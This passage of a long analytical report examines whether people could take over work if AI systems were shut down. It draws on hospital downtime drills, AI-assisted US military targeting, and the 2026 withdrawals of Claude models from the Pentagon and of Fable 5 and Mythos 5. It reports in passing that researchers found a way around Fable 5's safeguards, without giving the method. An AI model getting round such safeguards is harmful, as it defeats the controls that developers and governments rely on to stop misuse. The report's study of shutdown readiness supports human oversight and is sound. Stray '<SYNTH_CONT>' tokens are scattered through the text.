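No study appears to have compared how hospitals with and without drills fared in real outages. McGlave and colleagues recommend requiring hospitals to plan for incidents, but their study did not test whether planning saves lives. American health-data rules already require an emergency plan. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks to catalogue harms rather than to compare levels of preparation.

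The closest evidence is Ethan Larsen and Raj Ratwani's analysis of safety reports, which Stein and Godwin cite. In nearly half the reports, staff had not followed downtime procedures or had none to follow. This suggests that preparation matters, but it doesn't show how often prepared hospitals avoided an error, because staff seldom file a report when a patient comes to no harm.

Researchers could add drill records to the data on attacked hospitals and see whether deaths rose less where staff had practised. They would have to account for the fact that hospitals that drill often are probably also richer or better run. For now, the case for hospital drills rests on the faults they uncover, such as the Kaiser record copy that wouldn't open, and on the reasonable assumption that fixing these faults helps.

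### What paper can't replace

Much of this applies to AI. Any organisation can test its backup equipment, keep contact details where staff can reach them, decide which work to postpone and plan for the backlog. The hospitals' experience also shows that writing the plan may be more useful than running the exercise, although people might never write it without an exercise to prepare for.

A hospital that loses its records still has its doctors and nurses. McGlave and colleagues found no change in clinical staffing during attacks. The patient's history may be missing, but a doctor can ask questions, examine the patient and write down a diagnosis. Staff can use paper to store information and pass it on, as they did with the record system. But a benefits agency whose AI had decided claims for years could print a form for every claim and still have nobody able to decide one.

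Ulm's radiology plan illustrates this difference. Staff could still run the CT scanner, order scans on paper and read the images at the machine. They would lose the software that maps blood flow in the brain after a stroke or marks suspicious spots in the lungs. Paper can't replace that analysis, so a radiologist would have to work without the map and search the lungs unaided.

Outages are more dangerous where hospitals have already handed some calculations to computers. Straw and colleagues describe attacks in which cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, risking toxic errors. They also note that intensive care units often rely on machines to calculate doses and interpret trends.

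Outages can also demand more judgement than normal work. The checklist in *When all computers shut down*, written after a major attack on a general hospital, includes placing senior physicians at every station to handle medical and ethical dilemmas. The physicians had to decide whether each scan or laboratory test was worth the added difficulty and risk. If AI had taken over much of their diagnostic work and their skill had faded, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests is possible, they would have been less prepared to make these decisions just when the hospital relied on them most.

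A downtime drill can therefore go smoothly without testing whether staff can take over an AI system's work. To test that, organisers would have to withhold the AI's conclusions as well as its screens, give staff cases with known correct answers, and check their decisions against those answers.

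## American military targeting with AI and the work people would take over

AI does part of the analysis in military targeting, so the military can't replace it with paper the way a hospital can replace its record system. Public information about the US military's output and staffing allows a rough estimate of how many people would have to take over that analysis.

The military's main AI tool for targeting is the Maven Smart System, a platform for finding targets, choosing weapons and tracking strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform had more than 20,000 users in May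 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, the platform had about 80,000 users a year later.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual planning process, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units.

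Maven speeds up many of these steps, but people are still involved in them. The table combines accounts from CSIS, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Direct sensors to places of interest |
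| Spotting objects | Marks possible targets in the images | Check the labels |
| Listing targets | Summarises reports, sorts and ranks targets | Choose targets and rule out protected places |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks available units by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick one |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Give legal advice, then approve or refuse |
| After the strike | Shows live video and stores damage assessments | Judge the damage |

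Maven uses computer-vision models to spot objects in images. Language models were added later and work mainly with text. During the campaign against Iran in early 2026, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced.

Accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. A source familiar with its military use told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. Defense One calls it an add-on that helped other parts of Maven work together and did not recommend targets. But Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes The Wall Street Journal, which also listed target identification among Claude's uses.

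These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a model that summarises reports and sorts lists affects which targets an officer considers, even if the officer makes every selection. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets.

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, mostly students. The building had once been part of a military base next door, and American intelligence records didn't show that it had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Defense One argues that staff were producing targets faster than they could check them. Both explanations could be true, since the record was out of date before any AI used it, and a check against current imagery might have caught the mistake. Without AI, staff would have to do this checking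 while also finding and listing targets themselves.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (transcript in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Department of War, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite The Washington Post for a different claim with a similar number, that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the same period.

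Generating a target means putting it on a list, and militaries normally list more targets than they strike. It would be a coincidence if both figures were about 1,000, so someone repeating them may have confused the two. The figure for targets struck is better sourced because it comes directly from the military's most senior officer.

Caine said on 8 April that the campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) adds that 4,000 of them were dynamic targets, which appear once aircraft are already in the air. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had given the same total two days earlier. Some later accounts, including Kane and Chaudhry's, report this as 13,000 strikes, which isn't quite the same because one target may need several.

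| | Number | Average per day | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets generated, first 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Targets struck, first 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Targets struck, 38 days | over 13,000 | 342 | 4 minutes |
| Dynamic targets struck, 38 days | 4,000 | 105 | 14 minutes |

Staff had more than 86 seconds to choose each target, because many people worked at once and, according to Caine, the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. If staff had prepared 1,000 targets over 100 days, they would have needed to finish only ten a day. People without AI could do much of that work slowly in advance.

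Dynamic targets better indicate what people would have to take over in a hurry. Staff had to identify and check each one, match it with a weapon and approve the strike while aircraft were flying, about 105 times a day on average. A no-AI exercise that used only a prepared target list would leave out the work that depends most on speed.

It is also unclear how much of the tempo came from AI. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which could mean several hundred targets a day in 2003, without Maven. The two comparisons probably measure different things. The number of aircraft and weapons within range also limits how many targets a force can strike, however quickly its staff can list them.

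An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Project Maven, give a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds. American forces struck far fewer targets per day on average in Iran.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides the best-known staffing comparison. It describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, prioritising the rest and assigning them to firing units, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

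With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history, had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. On these figures, one person with Maven does the work of 100 without it:

2,000 / 20 = 100

If the 20 people lost Maven and worked at the 2003 rate, they would produce about 1 per cent of their usual output. Replacing all of it would take another 1,980 people. But the minimum service depends on what the commander needs, which may be far less than Maven normally delivers. If a tenth of the usual output were enough, the job would take 200 people, leaving a capacity gap of 180, or nine times the size of the cell.

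The estimate assumes that both cells did the same work, but Probasco doesn't define "performance" or give the number of targets or errors. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the 18th Airborne Corps was shooting at practice targets with software developers close at hand. The 2,000 may also include people whose work Maven doesn't do. If only 500 of them did work that Maven now does, the ratio would fall from 100 to 25.

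Another assumption is that output rises in proportion to staff. A cell of 200 would lose some time to coordination, so it would probably produce less than ten times as much as a cell of 20.

The estimate also assumes that today's staff have the skills and equipment of 2003. Many of them will never have done the work by hand, and some of the equipment may be gone. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If nobody has kept those systems running, today's staff would start from a worse position than the staff of 2003 did.

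Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has given a figure that allows a rough check. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data from different places and only 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven cut the collecting time to nothing, each analyst would have about 33 times as long for analysis:

100 / 3 ≈ 33

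This is a founder's recollection rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a ratio in the tens is plausible. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from putting all the data on one map, which ordinary software can do. If a shutdown stopped the AI models but left the map running, the capacity gap could be much smaller than the comparison with 2003 implies.

Switching off only the language models should have even less effect. The 18th Airborne Corps had matched the 2003 cell by early 2024, and Maven didn't include Claude until late that year. A cell that lost its language model could in principle go back to working as the corps did then, provided it still had the people and they remembered how. The 100-to-1 ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much the military depended on Claude.

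People could not take over some of this work at any realistic staffing level. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. People working without AI would again have to leave most images unseen, so an exercise should test whether they can choose which ones to look at.

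The Army's ambitions would widen the gap even if nobody lost any skill. Its leaders hope that units using Maven will choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people divided the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If commanders come to plan around this rate, they may struggle to say what lower rate they could accept.

### Orders to use more AI

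In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Officials must treat a supplier's ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when they buy models. They must also base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use the AI systems and what effect they have.

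The strategy should make it easier to replace one AI model with another. Suppliers will get regular practice at installing new models, and the strategy requires designs that let the department replace one component without rebuilding the rest. It does nothing comparable to prepare people to take over the work. A program manager whose funding depends on usage also has little reason to encourage staff to work without the system, even for a day.

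Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but think the department lacks the people and facilities to evaluate models in 30 days. A presidential memorandum repeated the deadline in June without specifying which office was responsible for the models' reliability. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will bypass models they don't trust. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations.

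Military use of AI is nevertheless growing fast. During the Iran campaign, peak daily use of language models in Maven rose by 4,425 per cent, or about 45-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That figure measures text processed, not work done, but it shows how quickly a staff under pressure can take up a tool it already has. In September, Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in Washington that Maven was expanding into logistics, supplies and budgets, Defense One reported. Stanley said of older methods, "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action."

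The Pentagon's AI chief also called keeping the chatbot Grok running without interruption a paramount national matter, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Under the stopping rule, this is a claim that C is very large. The official didn't say how the military would carry on if Grok had to stop.

In ordinary office work, some of the pressure to use AI comes from individual managers. Hegseth told all staff in December 2025 to make the department's new AI platform, GenAI.mil, part of their daily work (Arroyo, 2025). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed official who refuses to see any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. The official wants to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but the effect on their older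 skills depends on when they use the AI. Staff still practise writing if they draft a paper themselves and then ask the AI to criticise it, but they get much less practice if they start from the AI's draft.

Another official told Vincent that the department shouldn't "oversell where we are in the AI journey." Using Claude at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI. Most Pentagon offices could therefore still run a no-AI exercise with people who do the work unaided every day. These offices could write down their procedures and record how long each task takes now, before they have to reconstruct that information.

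### Military planning without AI

The published strategy does not require anyone to practise planning without AI, and one of its rules discourages such practice. Hegseth ordered a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". The strategy doesn't define "meaningfully". An exercise that began with AI and switched it off halfway would probably satisfy the rule, but organisers who left AI out altogether would risk their budget.

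The U.S. Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade, part of the 101st Airborne Division, spent a year introducing AI to all its staff sections, then took part in a large mock battle in Louisiana in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. He said this was because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and the job needed a skilled staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

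The brigade did use AI to analyse its mission, write orders and process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days, or one every 35 seconds. The staff therefore practised the judgement that would be hardest to replace, but not the paperwork or sorting reports. Without AI, they would have had a plan but struggled to send it out on time.

Bell kept AI out of this part of planning because it performed badly, not to preserve staff skills. The practice could end as soon as a better model is available, and the Pentagon already uses Maven to draft courses of action elsewhere. If the Army wants staff to keep the ability to do this work, it will need a rule that applies however well the AI performs.

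#### Reasons to practise

The most practical reason to rehearse without AI is that jamming could cut a headquarters off from language models it reaches over a network. Daniels, in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that the US military should assume most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Rehearsing for lost connections would also prepare staff for a deliberate shutdown, provided organisers removed any models that run on local machines.

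The other reason to rehearse without AI is to maintain people's skills. Military Strategy Magazine notes that the Army has tried generative AI in planning for several years, but that the technology's effect on human thinking remains unexplored. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, September 2026) discusses which skills soldiers must keep in an AI-first Army.

*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends simulated planning exercises with AI, interrupted by compulsory periods of reflection, to strengthen independent judgement and stop people from trusting the AI too readily. Reflection may well help staff question a plan, but it would probably not keep them able to write one. The airline pilots in the NASA simulator had spent years supervising automation and still made basic navigation errors without it.

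The Marine Corps has scheduled a tournament from December 2026 to April 2027 in which people play war games against an AI opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that players will also get a language model to help them review their games. The tournament should give players practice against a fast and adaptable enemy. But its stated purpose is to bring AI into war games, and it won't show whether a whole staff could plan an operation without AI.

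#### The cost in training time

Bell's results also show what a brigade would give up in an exercise without AI. With AI, the brigade could send out a preliminary order less than half an hour after receiving its own orders from division. In a defensive battle, its battalions had their orders ready 72 hours ahead of time, whereas brigades typically publish them at about the time enemy scouts appear. The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and their defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt by robots to break through.

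If the staff had written everything by hand, hundreds of soldiers might have lost some of that rehearsal so that far fewer could practise writing orders. A commander who opposed no-AI exercises could cite these results, though Bell did not make that argument. The Air Force made a similar calculation when it dropped electronic warfare from Red Flag.

The objection is weaker for exercises at a brigade's home base. The staff could work through an old training problem without AI while the rest of the brigade did other work. Umpires could then compare the plan and the time it took with the same staff's earlier plan and time using AI.

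## Two withdrawals of Claude models in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered the Pentagon to phase out all of Anthropic's products, and in June a government export order led the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. These events are probably the best evidence so far of what happens when many people lose a model they rely on, though nobody designed either as an exercise.

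### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude became the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024. In February 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI still ran only on unclassified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who conceded that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

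The dispute was about who should set the limits on military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, on the eve of the Iran campaign, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that he gave the Pentagon six months to do so because the technology was already part of its military platforms. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to businesses linked to foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reports that formal notice followed in early March.

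The Pentagon planned from the outset to replace Claude with other models. Hegseth gave Anthropic the six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Contractors were also replacing Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor who said ten of his firm's defence start-ups were already switching to another service.

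The military kept using Claude in the Iran war. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) presents this as a contradiction, although the order had allowed for it. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran to other models (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

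#### Why replacing one model took months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a different model is simple. The work around the installation is slow because a new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

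Withdrawing Claude also meant rebuilding what people had made with it. Air Force Times (2026), which carried the Reuters report, says that Maven used many prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rewrite parts of its software, and staff would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

The Pentagon did better than Saunders's estimate. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September.

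The department as a whole still missed its end-of-August target. On 10 September, 195 days after the order, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If he meant systems, the remaining tenth could have included some of the most heavily used.

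The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) criticizes the fact that nobody explained why the withdrawal came more than a month late. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. This explanation fits what contractors had predicted in March.

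#### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael also said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several of the BBC's sources said that people were still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The uses it describes include sorting satellite images and drone video and helping to identify possible targets. The BBC's Spanish-language version, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the department had used Claude for this kind of analysis through Maven.

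Both accounts could be partly right. Palantir may have moved the main version of Maven by the summer while some commands kept older workflows that still used Claude. Neither account is conclusive, because Michael had a reason to make the move sound quick and easy and the BBC's sources were anonymous. But the disagreement is a warning to anyone who has to confirm a shutdown, because seven months after a public order, officials and people familiar with the system did not agree on whether the model was still running in the military's best-known AI tool.

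#### What users did in the meantime

The clearest report of people taking work back came in March, when one Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were in some cases querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of asking Claude. This small-scale human takeover had begun within three weeks of the order, before Stanley's office could start moving the Iran operations to other models. People were the fastest replacement available for those tasks. The official called the change wasteful but gave no figures for how much longer the work took or how many mistakes people made.

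Other users put off the change. Six months' notice gave people time to prepare, but also a reason to wait. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Artillery crews and hospital staff lost time in much the same way when their systems failed.

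Reports about the replacements were more favorable in September than in March, but they came from different people. In March a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The models had improved in those six months, so both reports may be accurate, though Michael was unlikely to say publicly that the replacement was worse.

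Kahn noted that people who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong and check those places. When a new model replaces Claude, they keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Kahn therefore expected a slightly higher risk of over-trust soon after a switch. No published figures show whether errors rose, but switching makes some of the users' skill at checking less useful, even when the new model is just as good.

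### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials tried for hours the next morning to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. The Commerce Department then issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic cut off everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to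 check users' nationality in real time.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The written directive arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
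| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The time of the cut-off is known to within about two minutes because the developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied normally at 9:57 pm and returned an error at 9:59 (Willison, 2026), four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Anthropic had announced the withdrawal by about nine o'clock, so only users who were watching the news had any warning, roughly an hour.

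#### What people used instead

The error message Willison received included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order did not affect its other models. Customers could therefore often replace Fable 5 by changing the model name in their code.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen partway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. An agent that stops halfway through a long job may leave behind files that only it was keeping track of, and another model has to work out what is finished. No report describes people completing such jobs by hand.

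They probably couldn't have done so in time for the largest jobs. In an early test that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months. If the model had been withdrawn at noon that day, Stripe could have tried an older model, postponed the project, or assigned its engineers to at least another month's work.

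Most customers, though, had been using Fable 5 for only three days. They had no time to lose skills, lay off staff or redesign a department around it, and the models they had used the week before were still available. Losing Fable 5 was inconvenient but barely tested long-term dependence.

#### Cyber-defenders

Security teams had more to lose, because in April Anthropic had given about 50 organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to search their own software for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that on 2 June the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

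Some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview after the June withdrawal, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join but learned that it would no longer get access. Anthropic did not publish its criteria for deciding who kept the preview.

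Two days after the withdrawal, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including people from Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that the restriction shortened the already brief time defenders had to fix their systems before attackers made full use of AI.

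These are predictions by people who wanted the models back. Nobody seems to have counted the late patches or the attacks that followed. As a crude upper estimate, if the first 50 organisations found 10,000 flaws in about two months, losing every version of Mythos for 19 days would have delayed the discovery of roughly 3,000. The true number was presumably much lower, because some organisations kept the preview and all of them could use other models.

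Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also suggests that the loss was limited. The company tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the attack code at issue in Amazon's report. If weaker models do equally well at such tasks, defenders could have used those instead. The executives could reply that Amazon's report concerned simple flaws and that harder ones need the best model, and both arguments may be right.

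#### A return in stages

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passed them to Opus 4.8.

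Perez points out that this was a structured reopening, in stages and with evidence required, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening. Reopening also matters for the cost of a shutdown, because an organisation deciding whether to retrain its staff or wait needs some idea of how long the interruption will last. In June customers had no such information. On 27 June, after 15 days, Axios could report only that insiders expected Fable 5 back soon.

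### How the two withdrawals compare

| | Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What users lost | One supplier's models, in one department and its contractors | Two models, for all users |
| Time from order to reported end of use | About 220 days | Under five hours |
| Warning for users | Six months | About an hour |
| How long users had had the models | Over a year | Three days |
| Main replacements | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Older Claude models and rivals' models |
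| Return | None by late October | In stages, within 19 days |

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 faster than the Pentagon could remove Claude because Anthropic ran Fable 5 as an online service and could turn it off centrally. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems and had to change them one by one.

The two orders also differed in how much disruption fell on the government itself. In June the government allowed only hours, and customers bore nearly all of the disruption. In February the disruption would have fallen on the military at the start of a war, and the government allowed six months. Most civilian agencies, which presumably depended on Claude less, got no such period. This roughly fits the stopping rule, under which the stop comes later when C is high for whoever decides.

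The Pentagon may also have been patient because officials didn't think Claude was very dangerous in the first place. A senior official told Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that the department would make sure the company would "pay a price" for forcing its hand. If the supply-chain label was partly a punishment, the expected harm from another six months of use was small, and officials had little reason to hurry. An appeals court found the designation reasonable in September, so the security concern wasn't necessarily a pretext. But this withdrawal can't show how quickly the Pentagon would have acted if it had believed Claude was about to cause serious harm.

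### Whether they show that shutdown is feasible

The government ordered two withdrawals, and both happened without any reported collapse in military operations or at the companies that used Fable 5. These cases show only that a supplier can switch off a model for all its customers within hours, and that even a department that has used one supplier's models in wartime can eventually stop using them.

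But in both cases other AI models did most of the work afterwards, so the events are good evidence about replacing one model with another and little evidence about whether people could take over. If the June order had covered every model as capable as Opus 4.8, customers could not have followed the advice in the error message. If the Pentagon's order had covered all language models, Stanley's office would have had no replacement to install, and the staff would have had to keep working in Excel permanently.

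The Pentagon took seven months to change models, but much of the delay came from security approval and rewriting software, which people don't need in order to do a task by hand. The delay therefore doesn't show that human takeover would be even harder. People would need enough skill and enough colleagues, and neither withdrawal tested on any scale whether they had them.

Substitution also has a drawback when a shutdown is meant to improve safety, because the replacement may have the same fault. Anthropic said that all eight models it tested could do what worried the government about Fable 5. If so, customers who moved to one of them kept the same capability, and the withdrawal prevented almost none of the harm, at least from that technique. But an administration official told Axios that other models were no threat to national security because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set,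 which would make substitution safe. The public evidence on this technique favours Anthropic, but officials were probably also worried about what else a person could do with a stronger model once its safeguards failed.

In the stopping rule, moving to a second model reduces C, but if the second model is equally dangerous, stopping the first also prevents less harm.

### The case for several suppliers

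The Pentagon concluded that it should never again depend on one company. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind in a field where the leader changes every month. A second model would also help with a problem that concerned the judges who upheld the blacklisting. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

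In response, the department now uses several companies' models, and by April generals and previously uninterested investors were suddenly calling small defence start-ups, according to Stone (2026) in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

The policy is sensible because most reasons for stopping a model will probably concern one model or one company, such as a fault, a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a targeted government order. With a tested alternative already on the network, officials can stop the suspect model sooner and on weaker evidence. But the alternative has to be ready. In February the Pentagon could have bought three rival models, but none was yet running on its classified networks, and fixing that took much of the following seven months.

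Extra suppliers help less against anything that affects them all. Let q be the chance that any one supplier becomes unavailable in a year for its own reasons, c the chance of an event that removes every supplier at once, and n the number of suppliers. If the separate failures are independent, then

P(no model available at some point) ≤ c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

The right-hand side assumes the worst case, in which suppliers that fail in the same year are all out at the same time. As an invented example, suppose q is 5 per cent and c is 1 per cent, though nobody knows the real value of c. The chance of having no model is then about 6 per cent with one supplier, at most 1.2 per cent with two, and at most 1.01 per cent with three. Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk, but adding a third removes hardly any because nearly all the remaining risk comes from c.

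Some events of 2026 suggest that it isn't negligible. While Fable 5 was offline, the government also had OpenAI limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. The administration official who spoke to Axios said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. Such a rule applies to all models at that level, whoever makes them. Disputes over terms can also spread between companies. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. These limits resembled those Anthropic had wanted.

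Several models can also fail together because they run in the same place. If a department reaches four companies' models through a single platform such as Maven, a fault in the platform or a jammed connection cuts off access to all four.

Adding AI suppliers does not preserve people's ability to do the work themselves, and may make that ability easier to neglect. A manager with three models on contract can reasonably say that the office will never be without AI, and cut the staff who could work without it. In the simulation by Park, Kim and Han, skill fades according to how much work people delegate, regardless of how many companies they delegate it to.

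## Laws and proposals on working without AI

Several governments have passed laws that let someone halt an AI system or service. None of these laws seems to require the hospital, bank or ministry that uses the system to keep people who could do its work if it is halted.

### Forty laws, standards and company policies

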